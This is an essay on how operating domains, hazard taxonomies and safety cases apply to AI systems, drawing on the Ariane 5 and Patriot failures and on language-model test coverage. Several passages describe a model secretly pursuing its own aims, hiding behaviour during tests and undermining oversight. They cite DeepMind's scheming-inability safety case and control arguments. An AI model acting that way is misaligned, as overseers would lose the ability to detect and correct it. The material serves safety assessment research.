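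The specification for the unit required its processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The engineers were thinking of random hardware faults, for which a shutdown makes sense because the backup can take over. But the backup had the same software and was measuring the same flight, and it had stopped a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which processed it as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore the boosters loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

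Engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables at risk, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's load within 80 percent of its capacity, and because they believed those values had physical limits or large safety margins. This was true of horizontal bias, one of the three, on every Ariane 4 flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that belief.

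The partners in the project had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, even beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's trajectory. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers replaced the real units with a software model, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. After the accident, investigators fed the actual trajectory into the unit's software and reproduced the failure. ZVEI similarly warns chip makers that merely passing specifications down a supply chain does not capture how customers will use a part.

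People still disagree about what kind of error this was. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) disputes the view that poor software engineering caused the failure and looks for the cause in the engineering of the whole system. The board's evidence gives this argument some support. The supplier followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down, and a programmer with only that document could not have known Ariane 5's flight path.

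### What an investigator can point to

In both cases, people relied on how the system had performed in an earlier use. The Patriot's error would probably have gone unnoticed in Europe, since after three hours the range gate would have shifted by only about 20 metres. Ariane 4 had flown with the same conversion without trouble. Investigators could later quantify what had changed. The Patriot had run for more than 100 hours instead of a few, and Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4.

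Ariane's unit met its specification, but the Patriot's half-finished software change would have been a mistake in any mission. Neither system's operating limits were properly documented. The Army's designers expected the Patriot to run for short periods, but crews had no specific time limit to follow. The specification for Ariane's unit omitted its limit, so the board had to work it out from the code and the flight paths of the two rockets. The board recommended that engineers write all restrictions on use into the documents that reviewers see, and said that such a declaration should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

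If the Army had bought the Patriot as a general air defence system, with no stated targets or running time, GAO could still have found the clock error and calculated its size. But it would have had more trouble deciding whether the designers should have built the system to run for 100 hours or the Army should have switched it off sooner. The designers and the Army could each have appealed to what a reasonable person expects of an air defence system, with no document to settle the dispute.

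A developer could also use a written mission to shift blame unfairly, by declaring a very narrow one, selling the product for every use, and blaming the customer after an accident. The Patriot case suggests that an investigator has to compare the written mission with how the owner actually deployed the system, because the same Army that expected the batteries to run for short periods had placed them in permanent positions. That comparison is possible only if both the mission and the deployment are on record.

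If a pharmacy app built on a general-purpose model gives a parent the wrong dose for a child, an investigator can establish that the answer was wrong by reading the conversation, asking the model the same question again and checking the answer against a reference book. But to say that the pharmacy had used the model outside its mission, the investigator would need a statement from the developer limiting its use, such as "adult doses only" or "only where a pharmacist checks the answer". EU law attaches consequences to a change of purpose, but this also requires an original purpose to compare with.

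The Ariane board could reconstruct a limit that nobody had declared because a rocket flies a planned path, and engineers can compare one path with another. The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose model would be the developer's test questions. An investigator could compare the parent's question with those and perhaps find that the developer had never tested anything like it. But that is also true of many questions the model answers correctly every day, so the finding would not show that the pharmacy had done anything unusual.

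## A proposed operating-domain taxonomy for AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed that AI companies write the kind of statement an investigator of the pharmacy app would look for. She adapts the operational design domain from the car industry, with categories meant to suit any AI system, including general-purpose models. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, published the paper, which reached the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026.

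Khlaaf first argues that AI developers confuse system requirements with safety requirements. A system requirement describes what people want, such as a driverless car getting into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits the harm the car may do on the way. In her example, the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Developers who train a model to follow human intentions are working on system requirements, and Khlaaf objects when they call the result safety. Engineers can set the limit of 2 metres per second squared only once they know that the system is a car and shares the road with others. Nobody can set a comparable limit for a general-purpose model until somebody has decided what it is for.

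Khlaaf argues that most audits of AI systems test general properties regardless of where the system will operate. She calls evaluating the risks of general-purpose models "intractable" as long as they have no operating domain, because they have too many applications and each brings its own risks. Companies that build on such a model must also guess when it will stop behaving as intended.

Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle that might fly, float or drive. She concludes that evaluators should choose a use and assess the model for that, rather than begin by trying to test it for every conceivable task.

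The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because they sell the generic product. An aircraft engine may be closer, since one type of engine can go into several types of aircraft and regulators certify it separately. But its certificate sets limits on thrust, temperature and shaft speed that the aircraft's designers must respect. So the engine example also supports Khlaaf's conclusion, though it suggests that both the component and the finished product need limits.

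### Five categories and one hazard

Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories, and assessors fill in a table with one row per hazard. The last column here follows her example of a program that classifies photographs of skin as cancerous or not.

| Category | What it covers | Skin-cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application domain | The field of use, such as law, finance or human health | Human health |
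| Users and agents | Everyone involved, from end users to the people who label training data | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system where the hazard arises, such as its data, source code or interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language and race | Race |
| Assets | What an organisation could lose or damage, such as data, money or staff | Data |

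Under the category of users, Khlaaf lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" might have, because companies often cite this person as a safeguard without explaining what they are supposed to do.

In the skin-cancer row, the hazard is that the training data did not properly represent some groups of people. The trigger is someone using the classifier on skin that isn't white. The likely effect is more false negatives, in which the program labels a cancer as benign or misses it. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning its severity is critical and its frequency is probable. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The team would then choose a remedy, such as collecting more photographs of dark skin, and rate the hazard again, repeating the process until the remaining risk was acceptable.

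Both the number and the letter in the rating are debatable. A missed melanoma can kill, and death belongs in category 1 on Khlaaf's scale, so another assessor could defend 1B. Choosing the letter requires a probability, and Khlaaf's paper doesn't cover how to estimate it because researchers have yet to develop good methods.

The row is easy to fill in because the classifier performs only one task. The same hazard arises when someone sends a photo of a mole to a general-purpose chatbot, but there the assessor has to anticipate that use before assessing the hazard.

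### Counting the assessments

Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, in which assessors should consider every category and subcategory and how they interact. Her 17 application domains, eight kinds of user or agent and three types of interface make 408 combinations. Including her 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset raises the total to 54,264. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 9,000 hours, or five working years, to assess them all, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

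That figure is too high because many combinations are empty, such as the effect of a data labeller's marital status on the supply of computing power. But it is also too low, because the single entry "human health" has to cover the mole, the dose for a 14-kilogram child and a letter moving an appointment to Thursday.

A company with one product has much less work to do. A hospital that wants a tool for reading skin photographs needs only one of the 17 domains, which leaves 3,192 combinations and about 13 weeks' work. That is reasonable for a medical device. Khlaaf's method therefore suits deployers, who know what they are building, much better than it suits a developer deciding whether to release a model to everyone. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) similarly write that classical safety analysis, which engineers do largely by hand, is intractable for general-purpose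 models and the speed at which they change. They suggest automating it, perhaps with the models themselves.

A category such as "human health" also has no boundary that an instrument could detect, whereas a sensor can tell whether rain has exceeded 10 millimetres an hour. A domain like a car's for the skin classifier might, for example, accept only well-lit photographs of marks between 3 and 30 millimetres across, on skin types I to IV of the six-type scale that dermatologists use. The software could check some of these limits before answering, and the hospital could exclude skin types V and VI on the day it learned of the fault. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer subcategories, so her scheme has room for such limits, but it is not yet clear whether anyone can find them for ordinary language.

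The taxonomy is currently closer to a checklist for finding hazards than to a boundary. A deployer can use it to state conditions in advance, though only coarsely, and to start deciding what to test. It provides no way to detect that a system has left its domain, so nothing in it can trigger a fallback. A deployer can still narrow the domain by dropping a whole application.

### Hazards that follow the model

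McDermid and colleagues, who work on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, use "downstream" safety to mean assessing a product where it is used. Their example is a humanoid robot, which needs different precautions in different places. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force it can exert and make its control software highly reliable. In a factory, maintenance staff are most at risk, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

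Car makers have tried assessing components without a fixed use, which they call "safety elements out of context". One of the three York researchers advised on an electric motor that could drive each wheel separately, or one axle, or the rear wheels only. Analysing every possible arrangement proved harder than analysing an actual car, and a motor has far fewer uses than a language model.

"Upstream" safety means assessing the model itself, usually by testing its capabilities. AI companies do most of their safety work at this level, and it seems the right level for some hazards. If a model could guide someone through making a nerve agent, it would be dangerous in a chat window, a programming tool or the pharmacy's app. An assessor would find the same hazard in all 17 application domains. McDermid and colleagues liken such capabilities to what aircraft engineers call particular risks. When an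 engine bursts, its fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines together, so engineers treat the burst as a single event with consequences across the aircraft.

Even this hazard depends on conditions. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that explains how to make a biological weapon does harm only if a hostile person asks and can obtain the materials. Application domains don't capture those conditions. The risk depends on who can reach the model and which safeguards are in place, and a developer knows more about those than about its customers' tasks.

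### The inability argument

A developer would not need any of these conditions if it could show that its model is too weak to cause the harm. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues relies on this inability argument, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains.

A red team, people who attack a system to test it, works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model if there were no safeguards, as if its weights were public. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The model has to fail these tasks even after the developer gives it extra training to pass them, for instance on examples of people doing them. The developer also has to show that this training reliably brings out hidden ability, that the model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team was roughly as inventive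 as the people who might misuse the model. Clymer and colleagues expect the last point to be hard to show, because users will combine the model with other software in ways the team did not try.

If every step holds, the conclusion covers "any realistic setting", including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Developers can still use this form of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers the template claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". It also lists training a model to refuse dangerous requests as support for this type of argument, but that support is weaker because a model that refuses may still be able to answer.

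McDermid and colleagues doubt that an inability argument can be strong without a full understanding of the model, and they consider such an understanding unrealistic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It reports on six outside reviewers who spent three months examining Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims would need both the stealth of a top human and some awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

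The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, because both companies had access to a system where one mistake could spread widely, and the ordinary checks failed. How much harm a model can do therefore depends on which systems it is connected to, even if its abilities stay the same.

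DeepMind's argument covered only "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell which teams this meant, what they would use the model for, or whether it included all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory. A claim of inability was supposed to make such details unnecessary, but the reviewers found they could not judge the claim without them.

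### When inability runs out

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and to move to other arguments as models improved. The next is control, the argument that the model could cause a catastrophe but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it. The third is trustworthiness, the claim that a capable model will reliably choose to behave well. The last is deference, in which people rely on the judgement of other AI systems they have reason to trust.

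The inability argument applies to one hazard at a time, and a developer can lose it before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), this happened with Claude Opus 4. Because the danger was uncertain, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues instead that the model's extra safeguards against help with biological weapons were good enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as generally unable to rule out a given harmful capability, so other developers should expect to end up in the same position.

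A developer can argue for longer that its model is incapable of a task if the task is harder. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic concluded in 2026 that this model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to create a new chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic had changed its threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such teams and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic concedes that its models may give significant help, so the inability argument would probably have failed under the old wording. On dangerous biological research by skilled users, the Florida radio station WDBO quotes the company as saying that its 2025 models were well below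 the threshold, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain".

The setting matters again once a developer turns to control. The conditions the developer would have to state mostly concern access, which Khlaaf's taxonomy addresses only through its lists of users and interfaces.

### Where the York researchers stand

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) scheme from Habli, Hawkins and colleagues puts both levels in one safety case. An argument about the ethics of using a system rests on an argument about the whole system in its setting, such as a hospital ward. That argument rests on one about the model inside the system, whether specialised or general-purpose. The whole-system argument has to show that the system is safe within its operating context and remains safe when it leaves that context.

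In their example, researchers trained a program to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can harm patients, so the researchers counted any jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as too large. Clinicians had made such jumps in 3 percent of cases, while the program recommended them in 35 percent. After the researchers penalised large jumps in training and let the program take the relative change in dose into account, its figure fell to 8 percent. They could set a limit, compare the program with doctors and retrain it because they knew which drug and which patients it was for.

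Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities of general-purpose models are worrying "regardless of the specific context", such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, but they would not call a model safe or unsafe on that basis. They think developers should make sure, with high confidence, that a model doesn't behave this way, and assess its safety once somebody has settled where it will operate. This seems to me the right division of work, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its release to the public is the deployment and nobody settles where it will operate after that.

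Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more critical of the AI companies and of the researchers who write safety cases for them. In their view, these companies and researchers use the term "safety case" but omit most of the method. Safety engineers begin by defining the system, its context and its hazards, and they gather evidence from the first design decisions until the system is retired. People who write safety cases for frontier AI mostly argue, at release, that testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of how engineers design them, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They also question Clymer and colleagues' focus on catastrophes with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and ask who decides when a smaller harm counts.

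The York critics' own worked example, though, has no operating context in its main claim, which is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They support this claim with controls on two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For these hazards, they too argue about the model in general.

Buhl and colleagues had already answered the point about context by reading the term broadly, to cover mainly who can access the model and how. Clymer and colleagues likewise ask developers to begin with the setting in which the system will operate, and to justify assumptions, such as that customers will follow the terms of service. Both sides want a description of the context but disagree about whether describing access is enough. Describing access may be enough for risks involving weapons, but a pharmacy cannot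 learn anything about doses from it.

A deployer could fill that gap more easily if developers supplied their part of the safety argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They found that the company would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, much as an aircraft designer relies on the engine's certificate, and that developers of the most capable models don't currently provide one.

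Khlaaf's taxonomy appears to have had little uptake, and no major developer is known to have used her categories to publish an operating domain for a general-purpose model. Barrett and colleagues cite her, but for later work on how pressure to move fast weakens scrutiny. Most research on operating domains is still about cars. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) is about testing AI systems, but it uses the driving standard's definition and examples from the road, where engineers already have names and units for most of the conditions a system will encounter.

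## Whether language inputs can be parameterized like driving scenarios

To build a test grid for a language model like the one for a car cutting in, engineers would have to parameterize the model's inputs, describing them with a fixed set of variables whose ranges are known.

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, expects the test data for a machine-learning system to cover its whole ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works out how to demonstrate this for VerticalCAS, a system in development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The researchers divided the five variables in its ODD into steps: the difference in height (100 steps), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60) and the system's previous advice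 (9). This makes 55,296,000 combinations.

They then dropped the previous advice and fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed, which left 192,000 combinations. At 3,200 feet a minute, the most the ODD allows, an aircraft can change its height by only 533 feet in ten seconds, so two aircraft that are ten seconds from their closest point and more than about 633 feet apart in height cannot come within the 100 feet that counts as a near collision. They removed such cases, and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier test scenarios fell into only 2,001 of them, or 2.6 percent, and the software could list every empty one. Stefani and colleagues point out that filling a combination only shows that somebody ran a test there, not that the system gave the right advice.

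Five properties of the conditions make such a grid possible and useful, and road conditions mostly have them too. There are few variables. Each has a physical range, such as 0 to 60 seconds. The system behaves similarly at neighbouring values, so engineers can learn something about a height difference of 620 feet from a test at 610. Instruments can measure the values while the system runs. And engineers know, or can measure, how often each value occurs, so they can use test results to forecast how the system will perform in use.

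### Variables, sensors and frequencies in text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The huge number of possible text inputs doesn't by itself rule out parameterizing them. Car makers can't test every possible camera image either, but they manage because a few variables, such as rain and distance, account for much of what makes one image harder than another. Text also has plenty of measurable variables, with the numeric ranges engineers would want. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) uses a tool that extracts 124 properties of a sentence's structure, and picks 30 of them to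 vary. But "Can my son take two of these?" and "Can my dog take two of these?" would get nearly the same values on all of these properties, even though a dose of ibuprofen that is safe for a boy can poison a dog.

Sensors are harder to find for language inputs than for driving conditions. A rain gauge can measure rainfall directly, but software that checks whether a message describes an emergency has to interpret the message, so it is usually another trained model. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves neural detectors out of its method because engineers would also have to train and assure the detector, which would need an ODD of its own.

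Sometimes the relevant fact isn't in the message. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose AI system answers questions from about 240,000 articles. For some queries, an ordinary search finds nothing until a language model expands the query. The researchers tried four kinds of program to predict from the wording which queries needed expansion. The best of them barely beat using the language model every time, because whether a query needed expansion depended on which articles the encyclopedia contained, and the system could find that out only by running the search.

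Frequencies matter because a test score depends on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* illustrates this with a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94 percent accuracy, and reversing the numbers gives 86 percent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the expected accuracy for a user there is 90.7 percent. That calculation relies on existing counts of cats and dogs. A company that runs a chatbot can count the questions in its logs only after release, and the mix may change when a new feature or a news story brings in different users.

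### When only the wording changes

A test grid depends most on neighbouring values producing similar behaviour, because otherwise one test cannot represent the cases around it. For text, the closest neighbours are two versions of the same question.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from four benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics, and had a model write paraphrases. They discarded any that shared too many words with the original and ran two automated checks that the meaning was unchanged. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks 92 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers then put the questions to 13 models, using a setting that removes random variation from the answers.

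Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 47 percent of questions, a model got different results for different wordings, such as one right answer and one wrong one. Changes in opposite directions had cancelled out in the average. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then loses ten of those and gains nine others after rewording, its score falls by only one point although 19 results have changed.

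The worst figures come from very small models. GPT-4.1 gave mixed results on 30 percent of short factual questions, 15 percent of school mathematics questions and 8 percent of harder mathematics questions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent. All 13 models had the problem, but they are well behind today's best models, so current rates may be lower.

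The same pattern appears in work on medical images. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers. Adding a one-line persona to one system did change its accuracy. Formatting can matter even more. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trivial formatting changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points, and *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites others in which an extra space or a polite phrase changed a model's predictions.

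Rewording does not always produce a detectable shift in a model's overall behavior. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested how often models put protecting a subject ahead of the physical consequences of a decision. Four models showed no statistically reliable shift in that rate when 262 questions were reworded. However, Faghih and colleagues found that such overall rates can stay level while individual answers flip.

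Testers can still work with questions whose answers flip if they don't rely on a single test per case. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes dividing the conditions into classes until every case within a class has about the same chance of failure. Answers within a class can differ, so testers sample each class many times to estimate its failure rate. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, they need 299 tests in a row without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. *The Wording Effect* (2026) takes a simpler approach, reporting a model's worst and best accuracy across equivalent wordings next to the usual score. A deployer could base a safety case on the worst accuracy, but that figure would cover only the rewordings tested.

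### Cutting language into factors

Khlaaf's taxonomy is too coarse to generate a test. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at BMW, describes requests to an in-car assistant in finer detail, using 13 features. Six concern content, such as the type of venue, the cuisine and the minimum rating. Four concern style, such as politeness and slang, and three concern disturbances that speech recognition might cause, such as missing words. A language model turns each combination of values into a sentence, for example "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".

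The features make 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds a test, running all of them one after another would take 675 days. Engineers have a standard way to cut such numbers, called combinatorial testing. It assumes that most faults need only two or three particular values to coincide. Take three factors with two values each: polite or rude, short or long, English or Spanish. There are eight combinations, but four tests include every pair of values:

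| Test | Tone | Length | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polite | Short | English |
| 2 | Polite | Long | Spanish |
| 3 | Rude | Short | Spanish |
| 4 | Rude | Long | English |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors with five levels each give 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. But there are only 190 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of values, so the tests have to cover 4,750 pairs of values. One test covers 190 of them, so at least 25 tests are needed, and a few dozen are enough in practice. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate test sets like this.

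The guarantee covers only pairs. In the small example, the tests would miss a fault that appears only with long, rude messages in Spanish. With 20 factors, a fault that needs five particular values together occurs in one of 3,125 combinations, so 50 tests have less than a 2 percent chance of hitting it. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that testers can cover triples or larger groups, but larger groups need more tests. The guarantee also depends on how the tester chose the factors. *M³-Test* (2026) tests models on altered pictures and altered questions. If testers treat the picture and the question as two factors, covering all pairs means running every picture with every question. If they split each into a kind of alteration and its strength, a smaller set of tests covers "all pairs" but guarantees less.

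Sorokin and colleagues tried a version that covers every group of four values. In their safety tests on six models, it found about as many failures as picking combinations at random. Their own method keeps the requests that cause the worst responses, swaps features between them, makes small changes and tries again. On average it exposed 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods. A language model judged the failures and made mistakes, but the same model judged all the methods. The result suggests that failures cluster in certain regions, so many tests are wasted when they are spread evenly. Developers can use the search to find faults, but it gives no failure rate for ordinary use because it deliberately seeks out bad cases.

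A single phrase can also change the right response in a way the grid misses, even if testers run all 11,664,000 combinations. Suppose a driver tells the assistant, "Find us an Italian restaurant with parking, my wife's waters have just broken." Each of the 13 features has an ordinary value, but the right response is directions to a hospital. No test in the grid calls for that response, because every test in effect sets a fourteenth feature, "medical emergency", to "absent". The testers could add that feature, but the next driver might mention chest pain in a joke, or a child locked in another car, and those requests would need further features.

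This is the street-art problem that Ryan and McDermid raised about image recognition, but it is worse for text. A car can still measure the distance to an object it cannot identify, and brake. An unfamiliar phrase has no comparable distance to measure, and a model that refused every request containing one would refuse much of what people ask. People also deliberately search for phrases that a model handles badly, whereas rain does not change in response to a car's weaknesses.

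### Texts as points on a map

Another approach lets software find the dimensions. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that serves as a point in space, with texts about similar things close together. Testers can group these points into clusters and look for clusters without tests, much as Stefani and colleagues looked for empty combinations. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes this as a replacement for the coverage measures of ordinary software testing.

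*Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) applied a version of this method to NFCorpus, a medical search benchmark, and found gaps. The benchmark's test queries reached only 51 percent of the topic clusters. The clusters they missed, mostly on subjects such as statistical methods and clinical trial design, contained more than 1,700 documents. A similar number of new queries, chosen using the clusters, reached 90 percent. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses distance from known failures to guide the search towards different ones. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) identifies which of a model's internal concepts a set of benchmarks hardly activates.

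But the distances between language inputs depend on the embedding model used to measure them. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (2025) warns that some models pack related words more tightly than others, so testers have to settle on one model before they compare results. Physical distances don't have this problem, since 20 metres is closer to 15 than to 50 whoever measures it. Nearness in topic is also a poor guide to safety. "Can I take 500 mg?" and "Can I take 5,000 mg?" are about the same thing and probably land close together, though the right answers are opposite. Stefani and colleagues similarly note that inputs with different meanings can end up close together inside a neural network.

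The medical benchmark has a fixed collection of documents, so testers can count the clusters and meaningfully say that half have no test. Open conversation has no such collection, so testers can only map the texts they already have.

### Templates and simulated users

Testers who lack real conversations often write their own. The simplest way is to use a template, a sentence with gaps such as "I took [amount] of [drug] at [time], can I take more?" Each gap is a variable with a list of values, so a template gives testers the kind of grid that works for cars. But it also fixes in advance how users word the question.

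Simulated users, which are language models that play the customer, vary more. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) checks how lifelike they are by comparing them with people on eight dimensions, including intent, emotion, prior knowledge, and spelling errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) looks at politeness, how much information users give at once, whether they ask for clarification, and how they react to the system's mistakes.

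In the Danish encyclopedia, the difference between real and synthetic queries changed an engineering decision. Real users typed about seven words on average, often just a topic such as "human anatomy", while synthetic queries had between 10 and 20 words. Hussain and Nielbo report that more than 90 percent of the synthetic queries needed a language model's help, compared with 27.8 percent of the real ones. The two percentages don't seem to measure quite the same thing. Ordinary search found articles for about 60 percent of the queries in one synthetic set, so only about 40 percent of that set needed help by the standard used for real users. That is still a large error for a company deciding what to pay for. A similar error in deciding which doses to test could have hidden the common cases.

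### A customer asks about a dose

A customer could ask the assistant in a pharmacy's app whether she can take another painkiller. A tester might begin with five parameters: 40 products, five age bands, six languages, three levels of urgency and four lengths of conversation. That makes 40 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 14,400 combinations. Covering every pair of values from different parameters takes only 240 tests. The full grid is tiny by the standards of this field and would take 20 hours to run at five seconds per test.

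But these cells don't work, because they group together requests that need different answers. For example, one cell might contain adults who ask in English, without urgency and in their first message, about Tylenol Extra Strength, a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). The label allows two caplets every six hours and at most six in 24 hours. One customer took two caplets seven hours ago and nothing else that day, so she may take two more. Another took two caplets four hours ago, so he may not. A third took "some this morning", which isn't enough information to tell. All three are in the same cell, so no single failure rate applies to it.

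Adding the amount, the hours since the last dose and the total for the day would separate them. These are physical quantities with ranges, like the gap in a cut-in, which makes dosing one of the more promising subjects for a grid. But the values are hard to read from people's questions. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and marks each one yes, no or unclear according to the drug labels. Of these, 42 lacked key facts or needed a clinician's judgement. A simple program that extracted drugs, doses and times by pattern matching, then applied the label rules, could process only 38 of the questions and got 13 right.

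Language models can answer every question, but not reliably. Eight models were right between 44.8 and 62.2 percent of the time, and answering "no" to everything would have scored 49.6 percent. They approved between 14 and 60.5 percent of the doses that the labels forbid. GPT-4o-mini accepted 2,000 mg twice a day because the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose was 1,000 mg. Reminding the models to check for missing facts made all eight more cautious, and GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving forbidden doses. But its accuracy fell to 30.9 percent, apparently because it now called most questions unclear. Stronger models will probably do better, but a grid would still have to deal with customers who may leave out the number that decides the answer.

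Even eight parameters leave out a great deal. She may also have taken a cold remedy that contains acetaminophen, have liver disease, or be on a blood thinner. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tests models on cases like these, where a drug suits the symptoms but conflicts with the patient's condition or other medicines. Kousar and colleagues excluded children, prescription interactions and long-term illness from their questions so that the labels alone could settle most answers. She may misremember the strength of the tablets. She may say in her eighth message that they are for her daughter, which changes the age band. Or she may be asking how much is dangerous because she wants to harm herself, in which case the conversation should not be about the correct dose.

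### Deployments narrow enough to describe

*Grading the Graders* (2026) requires the boundary of any such domain to be a test on the form of the input, which the developer declares in advance and software can run before the system answers. A developer can't define the domain as whatever the system gets right, since any system is reliable on the cases where it succeeds. One of the paper's examples is the Alvarado score, which doctors use when they suspect appendicitis. Its domain is patient records with all eight required fields filled in.

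The pharmacy could meet this condition by replacing the chat with a form. The customer scans the packet, enters her age, the time of her last dose and her total for the day, and ticks any other medicines and conditions on a list. The software can reject an incomplete form or an age under 12 and pass the customer to a pharmacist. If a fault appears with one product, the pharmacy removes that product from the list. The form therefore allows all five functions of a domain. It can't catch a customer who enters the wrong time, just as a ladder's weight limit can't catch an owner who misjudges his weight.

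With such a form, though, a table of label rules could determine the dose, and a language model would be useful mainly for explaining it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. A deployer who can specify it has often removed the reason for using the model. Exceptions include sorting scanned invoices into 30 categories and extracting the delivery date from a standard contract. The documents vary in wording and layout, but they come from a known source with known frequencies, the set of allowed outputs is short, and software can send anything that doesn't fit to a person.

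Systems that answer from a fixed collection are a middle case. The Danish encyclopedia's system does not answer when its search finds no articles, and this fallback works because software can check for that condition every time. The check does not show whether an answer is right when the search does find articles. For an encyclopedia or an in-car restaurant guide, this may be good enough, since most mistakes there do little harm.

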